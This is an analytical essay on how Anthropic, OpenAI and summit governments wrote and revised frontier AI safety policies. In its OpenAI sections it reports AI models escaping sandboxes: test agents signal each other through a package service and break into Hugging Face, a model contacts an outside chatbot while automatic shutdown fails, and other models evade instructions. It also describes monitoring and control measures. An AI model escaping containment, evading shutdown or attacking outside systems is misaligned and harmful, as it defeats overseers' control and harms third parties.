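The other documents are risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover the overall danger from its released models and from any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals have dangerous models too, it must say so, and both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about 60 pages to whether the company's models might harm people by pursuing misaligned goals. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of the report's argument.

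The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the risk, but the company has also allowed review that was not required. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. Public disagreement gives outsiders more information than the promise to pause did, though it cannot stop a model.

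Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

| Version | Tighter or clearer | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Makes clear that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to reach the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, 29 April | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
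| 3.3, 26 May | The threshold for new biological weapons covers harm comparable to COVID-19, where it had covered only far worse harm | A model must be able to replace a rare specialist, where significant help had been enough |
| 3.4, 8 July | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report | At least 200 employees see the full report, where all staff with regular clearance had seen it |

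Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for AI research, which Anthropic has found hard to define. It now requires, roughly, that AI progress double in pace, probably because AI is doing the research. If effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth, since two ordinary years multiply to 9 × 9. If growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI brings it back to ninefold, then AI has doubled the pace researchers could have managed alone. But progress is no faster than before, so the model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic argues that only real acceleration indicates runaway progress, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

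### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, politicians had turned against regulation, and no company could build the most demanding safeguards alone.

The ambiguity was worst in biology. Models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, and slower studies took so long that more powerful models were out before they ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments and rivals into acting together, but uncertain results alarmed hardly anyone. Still, uncertainty does not by itself justify dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic had faced the same problem in May 2025 and responded by adding safeguards.

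ASL-3 was different because it was feasible. RAND's Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

However, Anthropic says in the same announcement that it recognised in 2023 that later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company, and hoped governments would have stepped in by then. The political reason therefore matters most of the three. Federal policy had come to emphasise competitiveness and growth, and had made little progress on safety. Some governments required companies to publish safety frameworks, but those laws did not make rivals pause.

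Karnofsky writes that he wanted the change mainly because of flaws in the policy's design, and that poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update". He had been pushing for the change for about a year.

Karnofsky says the promise made Anthropic's judgements worse. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds requiring protection against states. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without a pause, which might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Staff could work on projects unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope the thresholds were far away. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could greatly damage the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he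 felt the pressure himself.

This is a serious argument, and it would apply to any costly conditional promise. If a company loses a billion dollars whenever testers report a danger, the testers should be independent of the company. One remedy is to reduce the company's loss, and another is to have outsiders do the testing. Anthropic mainly chose to reduce the loss, with some outside review.

Karnofsky's two explanations are also harder to separate than he suggests. The design was flawed largely because no other company had to follow it. He concedes that a slowdown might be right for Anthropic if the rest of the industry would behave similarly. If governments had imposed the same thresholds on every company, reporting a danger would have put Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage to its competitors. The lack of regulation was therefore part of the reason for removing the promise, even if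 it was not a new development.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky acknowledges that people had come to think of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He says he would have proposed something far less ambitious in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable.

Critics on the forum where Karnofsky published his post thought this understated what had happened. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, had contrasted it with the company's vaguer statements about not pushing AI forward, and had said that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. The critic made an exception for Karnofsky, whose own comments had been consistent. Another critic thought that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen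 few specific examples of who had promised what to whom, or of who had made important plans because of it.

The recollections are hard to check, but Anthropic's own words support the critics. The company called the policy a public commitment, and in 2023 its escape clause covered only an extreme emergency. A new employee reading it that autumn would have had no reason to think ordinary competition could cancel the pause. The wider clause of October 2024 strengthens Anthropic's defence, but only with regard to people who relied on the policy after that date.

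In Anthropic's defense, it had kept the right to amend the policy, announced the change openly, and made it before any model had forced a pause, so it withdrew the promise without having broken it. One critic replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they can delete the commitment whenever they like. That objection is mostly correct, and it applies to every voluntary commitment a company can edit. Such a commitment can make a change embarrassing and force the company to explain itself, as happened here, but it cannot prevent the change.

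Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They found that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards and had weakened only its future obligations. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they had already thought a real pause unlikely. They also value the information in the risk reports, although Anthropic still mostly assesses itself.

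Williams and Freund's finding rules out the simplest cynical explanation, that a company stops paying for safety as soon as public attention fades. It is a much weaker answer to the critics, because a promise to pause is entirely about future safeguards. Williams and Freund think removing the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals, or board approval for its most capable models, without giving up much. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

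They also judged Anthropic's sincerity by whether it campaigned for laws that bind every company, as it ought to if the problem is that no company can act alone. In March they thought its efforts fell short. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company published proposals in June under which governments could block risky models. Those proposals are at least consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave.

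### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, the kind of threshold that had worried Karnofsky. It sold shares to the public shortly afterwards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this conclusion on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

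Version 3.0 had based this threshold on the old AI R&D-5, and Karnofsky says the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at that point. Anthropic has since changed the definition, so nobody can be certain that the old threshold would have applied on the same day. But Anthropic very probably removed the promise less than a year before it would have had to keep it or use the escape clause. The designers' bargain with sceptics was always most likely to fail at that stage. Karnofsky partly confirmed this when he was asked why Anthropic had not waited until the last possible moment. He answered that the moment might come relatively soon and that a change then would look worse.

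On 30 November, Dario Amodei nevertheless announced a delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. His essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow it down. He also wants the law to block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Ortutay. Such a law would apply a version of the rule Anthropic had removed to every company.

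### How far fading pressure explains the change

When Anthropic dropped the promise, public concern was still at about its summer 2023 level, according to Pew's polls from 2025 and 2026. Officials had not withdrawn a demand for a pause promise either, since the idea had not come from them.

The prospect of a law that would make competitors pause too had faded. The policy's designers had at least hoped for such a law. Without that prospect, Anthropic would have lost its position by pausing as promised, and would not have slowed the industry much. If strong regulation had looked likely in early 2026, Anthropic would have had less reason to remove the promise and more reason to wait.

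The pre-emption theory also predicts that a company will drop the costly parts of a pledge once the threat of law recedes, and Anthropic did drop the costliest part. In other respects the theory fits badly. If Anthropic had promised to pause in order to avoid regulation, it probably would not have asked for regulation four months after withdrawing the promise, or kept paying for filters that annoy its customers. The company's financial interests still deserve some weight, because a long pause could have badly damaged a business that raised $81 billion from investors that November, and the people who judged a pause unwise stood to lose from one. Their reasons may be sincere, but outsiders cannot measure how much the money influenced them.

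Weaker government pressure was therefore probably a necessary part of the explanation, but it does not explain the timing, since the political climate had changed well before February 2026. The approach of the thresholds explains the timing better. The delay in November suggests that outside pressure still had some influence on Anthropic without a written promise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay came after months of incidents in which AI models had appeared to evade human instructions, and amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. The company's shares rose on the news. The six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the several-year pause Karnofsky had feared, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

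## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had already paused training twice in 2026 when Anthropic announced its delay that November. Since 2023, OpenAI had promised in its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, to stop developing any model that became too dangerous. But both pauses followed accidents in its research systems, which the framework only partly covered.

### A summit, a rival and a boardroom fight

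OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness in late October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. In an update written for the summit, OpenAI said the team would lead its work on catastrophic risk, and promised a framework with "a spectrum of actions to protect against catastrophic outcomes". It published the first version of the framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December.

The summit explains the October date well. The British government had asked companies for their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause. OpenAI had not yet published a policy of this kind, so it announced a team and a plan. The summit is a weaker explanation for the December document, because the summit had ended by then and OpenAI could have left its promise vague.

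OpenAI could also draw on a rival's policy, which Anthropic had published five weeks before OpenAI announced its Preparedness team. Both companies tied levels of danger to safeguards and named a point at which development would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features such policies share. But researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked together on much of this structure in the May 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks, so OpenAI could have reached a similar design without copying Anthropic's policy.

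OpenAI promised the framework in October, but before it published the document, the board fired Altman on 17 November and reinstated him within days. The boardroom conflict therefore cannot have produced the framework. It may have influenced the rules on who makes the final decision, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

OpenAI had no serious accident of its own to respond to in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that many of the dangers in the framework were theoretical at the time. Before a third summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) presented the framework as progress on its commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. The framework came out five months before the Seoul summit, so OpenAI was counting earlier work as progress on its Seoul commitments.

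### How the first version worked

OpenAI tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical, according to a summary in the Longterm Wiki. It graded every model both without safeguards and with them, and the grades with safeguards determined what the company could do.

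OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high or critical after safeguards, and it could not further develop one that still scored critical. Fortune (2025) describes the first rule as a promise not to release anything above "medium risk".

OpenAI would grade a model as high risk if it could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The company would then train the model to refuse such requests and test it again. If it refused almost every time, the grade would fall to medium and OpenAI could release it. If the grade stayed high, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it.

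The retest showed only that the model refused OpenAI's testers. A determined user might still find a jailbreak that the testers had not tried. OpenAI later called the method "flawed" and abandoned it.

An internal Safety Advisory Group studied the results and made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. On paper, this let the board check Altman. But a month earlier the board had used its much greater power to fire him, then backed down when the staff rebelled. Directors who remembered that would probably hesitate before blocking a launch he wanted.

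### The second version, clause by clause

OpenAI replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists changes, but some of the most important differences appear only when the two versions are compared.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked dangers | Cyberattacks, four kinds of weapon, persuasion, model autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI that improves AI |
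| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Moved to a list for further research |
| Self-copying | Part of model autonomy | Moved to the same research list |
| Grades | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical only |
| Release | Medium or lower after safeguards | Allowed at High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Not if still critical after safeguards | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
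| Checking safeguards | Repeat the danger tests with safeguards on | Assess the evidence for each safeguard |
| Careless rivals | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |
| Final decision | Leadership, with the board able to reverse it | The same, and the advisory group cannot block a decision |

The release rule changed less than its wording suggests, because both versions let OpenAI sell a model with dangerous abilities if it had contained them well enough. But the 2023 rule tied that judgement to a test score, while the 2025 rule leaves it to the advisory group and the chief executive. The new method is better at catching safeguards that do well in one test but fail in use. It also gives an executive who wants a quick release more discretion to decide that the evidence is good enough.

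OpenAI gave several reasons for the rewrite. It said its models had been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards but would soon be strong enough, so safeguards needed more attention than measurement. It was also releasing models more often. Every covered model would now go through automated tests, and the advisory group could ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials, when it wanted more evidence.

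The first reason implies that the 2023 limits had not yet kept a dangerous model off the market, because OpenAI did not think it had built one. For its first sixteen months, the framework required little of the company beyond the testing.

The Critical threshold for AI that improves AI is unusually definite. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (4 weeks instead of 20, for example) and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's current threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, though the two companies measure progress differently.

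### Why persuasion went

OpenAI now tracked only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It would instead deal with political manipulation through its usage rules, its instructions for how models should behave and its investigations of misuse.

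Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni thought the change was a mistake and that a safety researcher outside the company defended it. The defence has some force, because a propaganda campaign usually does its damage gradually and a company can ban the accounts behind it, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen. But OpenAI knew this in 2023 and still tracked persuasion.

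OpenAI removed the persuasion category while public concern about AI was still close to its 2023 level. Of the four original categories, persuasion was the closest to fake images and deception, which were among the things that newspapers, voters and President Biden worried about most in 2023. If public concern had been keeping the framework in place, persuasion should have been one of the last categories OpenAI removed.

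Legislation later led OpenAI to restore part of what it had removed. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how it complied with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The document covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the old persuasion category.

### The escape clause

OpenAI's escape clause lets it lower its requirements for one area of danger if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

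The reasoning depends on what attackers could do without OpenAI's model. For example, a rival's unprotected model might already help 100 attackers a year. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, its own model might help 50, but 49 of them could have used the rival's. The change would add only one attacker, and OpenAI could argue that this was not a meaningful increase. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is more capable, because the same 49 people could then do more harm with it.

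The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's is also weaker than it looks, because almost any safeguard meets it if the rival has none. The least careful company in the industry therefore sets the minimum.

OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic, which had widened its escape clause six months earlier. A footnote in the 2025 framework acknowledges that OpenAI's new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, so OpenAI's staff had read a version that contained the wider clause. But the terms differ, because Anthropic could act when a rival was only about to pass a threshold, and then had to lobby for regulation, whereas OpenAI has to wait until the rival has the model and then announce what it is doing.

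A news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), attributes the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. It also mentions accusations that OpenAI was lowering its standards to release models faster and publishing its safety results late. No summit or law forced OpenAI to make the change that April, and competition is the pressure that best fits the framework's text.

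The critics included former staff such as Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. He complained that the company had quietly stopped requiring safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are existing models with extra training for a particular purpose. The new text does exempt most modified versions of a model below High, unless there is reason to expect a large jump in ability. The week before, Adler and eleven other former employees had filed a brief against OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit over its corporate structure. The brief shows how little they trusted the company's leaders, but they filed it too early for it to be a response to the second version.

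### The accidents of 2026

Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could reach the framework's High capability level. The company had not planned for trouble from models it had no immediate intention of selling.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a trial of a model built for very long tasks with a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored access for some staff.

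A much worse failure had happened at the start of that month. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced, on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for fetching software packages. They then used the same service to reach the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

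OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. The 2025 framework concentrated on models that OpenAI was about to release or use widely inside the company. It required good security for models rated High during development, but reserved its strictest development rules for those rated Critical.

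OpenAI immediately stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, discloses that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

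OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its stronger models. Fortune (2026) reports that staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

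Astra was therefore the first real test of the pause promise. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many of its Astra jobs, but in August it was still running some training and tests that met its new security rules. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether those rules were the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI can argue that they were, since it had written them for models like Astra. But it had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and when it confirmed Astra's grade it was still referring readers to the April 2025 version.

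OpenAI did not invoke the escape clause in its August announcement, although Anthropic had already disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI as telling reporters that the new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach but part of a wider tightening as models improved. The breach must have caused the first halt, which came straight after it and a month before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The framework's threshold explains the rule OpenAI added after 7 August, which applied only to Astra and required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

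Some news that summer suggested less caution. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied it. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams were now responsible for different dangers, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still existed above them, and so about whether anyone below the head of safety was looking at all the dangers together.

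### A second escape and a second pause

On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

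Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the model first got out, but they took nearly three hours. The harm was trivial, but one of the safeguards had failed within a few weeks of taking effect.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally each would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so it had not promised to stop training without a safety case.

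OpenAI described its revised system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now goes through three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time it moves up a stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Evidence of good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
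| Public release | Customers | The same evidence and filters, plus investigations of misuse |

The middle stage differs most from 2023, when OpenAI mainly asked whether it could sell a model. An employee's AI assistant can now change the company's own software, so OpenAI treats the move from research to ordinary staff use as a major increase in danger. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI says it may halt training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

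OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and sets teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. A central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if no researcher has built a stop function into the program. This addresses the shutdown that failed in September, but doesn't reduce the time people take to give the order.

### Whether accidents did more than alarm

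The accidents changed OpenAI's conduct far more than the alarm of 2023 had. That alarm helped produce a team and the Preparedness Framework at a time when no OpenAI model was close to the framework's limits. In 2026 the company stopped profitable work twice in three months, delayed its largest training run and rebuilt the systems it trains models in.

The accidents were partly tied to outside pressure. The Hugging Face breach led to a Senate investigation, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to look careful. Those pressures probably affected how much it published and how far the later rules went. They don't explain the first halt well, because engineers would have wanted it as soon as they found that a model had broken out of their network.

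The 2023 framework still mattered because OpenAI had defined a critical level of hacking ability years before it built Astra, and in August that definition gave staff an agreed reason to treat the model differently. Without the breach, OpenAI would probably still have restricted Astra. It would have been much less likely to start monitoring ordinary research runs, because the framework did not require it and no campaigner or senator had asked for it in 2023.

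OpenAI still decides for itself when a pause ends, and it has told governments and rivals that it does not want to pause alone. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that the company wanted all developers to prove their safeguards at agreed thresholds, because its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its 2025 escape clause had addressed the same problem by letting OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival was careless.

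## British requests, the Seoul pledge and policies written to a deadline

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked the leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic published its scaling policy that month, when no other company had one. By late 2025 METR listed twelve companies with such a policy, and several had published theirs within days of a summit. Safety researchers designed scaling policies, but officials probably did more than anyone else to spread them.

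### What officials asked for

Six companies published replies on 27 October, five days before the summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names them as Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Inflection replied three days later.

UK officials asked about nine areas. Six came from the commitments companies had made to the White House in July, as the government explained in its guide to safety practices. The officials added monitoring for misuse, checks on training data and "responsible capability scaling", their term for what a scaling policy does.

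The companies could answer much of this with material they had already prepared for Washington. The question about capability scaling was harder to answer, because most of them had never said when they would stop. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the question, in which officials requested any policy, finished or in draft, that a company used to decide how to develop and release more capable models, including "the conditions under which you'd consider it unsafe to continue".

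The government published its own guide on the same day as the replies. In it, officials favoured thresholds so precise that any two observers with the same information would agree whether a model had crossed one. Companies could also set a lower warning threshold, so that their safeguards would be ready before a model became dangerous. Companies would tell the government when a model crossed a threshold and again before its release. But officials described the guide as a "potential menu" and said they were not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

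### Six answers to one question

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the replies with the guide in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. A group of 15 researchers gave each company up to two points for each of 42 practices.

| Company | Reply on capability scaling | Score across all nine areas |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A published policy | 82% |
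| Google DeepMind | A framework in preparation, with a sketch of how it might work | 75% |
| Microsoft | Joint reviews with OpenAI before release, and a reference to OpenAI's unfinished policy | 75% |
| OpenAI | A promise to publish a policy | 74% |
| Amazon | No policy, and some questions about how to measure capabilities | 58% |
| Meta | An account of past work and the White House commitments | 48% |

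The totals are a little unfair, because the researchers marked the companies against a guide that the government had only just published. That objection does not apply to capability scaling, because officials had asked each company directly when it would stop.

Google DeepMind (2023) gave the most detail of the companies without a finished policy. It was considering sorting its models into risk categories. Before training a model, staff would assign it a category based on how similar models had performed, with some margin for error. During training, they would watch for signs that it was doing much better than predicted. After training, the category's safeguards would apply by default, and developers would have to persuade an expert committee to relax them. DeepMind thought the models of the day were unlikely to need these measures.

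Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, mostly referred officials to OpenAI's reply. But it also described a joint board that, since 2021, had reviewed models above certain capability thresholds before either company released them. So the companies had a threshold of a kind before ChatGPT existed. It had little effect at first, because GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review, according to OpenAI. The board's decisions also covered only the release of models, not their training.

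Amazon wrote that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond what a malicious person could already do with internet access. For future models, it said companies and scientists first needed to agree on what a "capability" is and how capabilities relate to risk. Those are fair points, but Amazon named no condition under which it would stop.

Meta (2023) did not answer the question. It wrote instead that it had joined the White House commitments because they reflected "the things that we have been building into our products for years", and that it looked forward to more discussion at the summit. Its whole answer on monitoring misuse after release was "See response above", although such monitoring is very difficult once anyone can download a model. Inflection (2023) gave a slightly better answer. It promised to scale up in phases and said a model that failed its internal tests could not launch,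 but it set no thresholds for dangerous abilities.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite halt to the development of AI smarter than people, published two more rankings in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), one by Nate Soares and one by Matthew Gray. They disagree about the order of the best replies, but both put Amazon second to last and Meta last, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's group had. Gray described Meta as "fighting the brief". He was too hard on Microsoft, accusing it of never mentioning biological risks when it had promised outside testing that would cover biosecurity.

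Reviewers also disagreed about whether the exercise was worth much. *On the UK Summit* called it an excellent development because outsiders could now compare the companies and press them to improve. Soares thought written answers mattered far less than what companies did. Gray added that replies are hard to judge unless a company says something foolish. For example, one company offered at most $15,000 for reports of flaws and another offered $20,000, and he could not see that the difference meant anything.

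The request led to a public record of which companies had no plan for dangerous models, but not to a new scaling policy in time for the summit.

### Public alarm or expert advice

On 19 September, the day Anthropic published its policy, Donelan told Parliament who would advise the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) lists seven people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the main designer of scaling policies. No published record shows that Christiano wrote the question about capability scaling, but he was advising the British government in the same month that it asked companies for the kind of policy he had designed. Ministers are unlikely to have got the phrase "responsible capability scaling" from voters.

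In the same statement Donelan noted "growing concern" about the safety of advanced AI, without saying whose. The day before the companies published their policies, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said in a speech that safety principles for AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and preventing nuclear war, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). The scientists and chief executives who signed the extinction statement had made the same comparison in May. The alarm that reached the prime minister therefore came partly from experts and partly from the companies he was about to question.

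With the replies, the government published a survey of nine countries in which 62% of Britons supported a government-backed AI safety institute and 76% wanted independent experts to test powerful AI. Sunak had announced such an institute the day before publication. The survey shows that voters liked the idea of testing when a pollster described it, but not that they had been asking for thresholds or pause promises.

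Donelan gave her reasons to the House of Commons a week after the summit, saying that ChatGPT had surprised everyone and that the government could not dismiss "countless experts" who warned of losing control (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Most likely, ChatGPT and the publicity around it made ministers want a summit, and specialists then told them what to ask for. Without the surge, Christiano would probably not have been advising a minister.

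The companies were not replying under threat of a British law. Donelan told the Commons that "we will eventually have to legislate", but also that a law would take about a year and the next models would arrive within six months. When Matt Rodda, for the Labour opposition, asked what would happen if a company no longer wanted to cooperate, she described no way of stopping it. Companies may still have worried about regulation from Washington or Brussels, but fear of British regulation explains very little of why they replied. Publishing a few pages took little effort, and a company that refused would have stood out at a summit its chief executive was due to attend.

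Rodda's question soon became a practical one. Donelan had called the summit's agreement on government testing before release "truly a game changer". The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official record of that session, says that political and company leaders "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to such testing had not yet given the British institute access before release. Computer Weekly asked the government about the lack of access and about making commitments compulsory. According to its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the government answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

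### The pledge made in Seoul

The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, and sixteen companies signed the text in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to cover four things:

1. the thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk "intolerable" unless it had reduced it;
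2. how the company would keep its models below those thresholds;
3. what it would do if a model reached one;
4. a promise, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies also promised to give staff clear responsibility for these commitments and to tell the public how they were carrying them out. They could withhold information that would increase risk or that was too commercially sensitive to justify publishing.

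The Seoul pledge was much stronger than the White House one. The companies agreed to produce a particular document by a particular date, and anyone could check whether they had. They also promised to pause, with no exception for careless rivals. But each company chose its own threshold for intolerable risk. If one company set its threshold at a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe and another set it at 1 in 10, both would have kept the pledge.

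*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the time, called the Seoul pledge close to the best possible commitment. The post also complained that people mostly noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not, and that almost nobody paid attention to what the plans said or whether companies followed them. If so, a company could improve its reputation by publishing almost any plan.

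The Seoul signatories came from a much wider range of countries than those in Washington. Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI* lists Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada, along with Elon Musk's xAI and most of the large American developers.

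Ten of the sixteen appear on METR's list of companies with published policies. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu do not. METR may have left out documents it did not count as scaling policies, so the true number could be higher. Of the ten, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a policy before the summit. The other seven did so after promising to, which is the best evidence that governments caused some of these policies.

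### The dates

| Policy | Published | Distance from a summit |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, first version | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Meta, first version | 3 February 2025 | A week before Paris |
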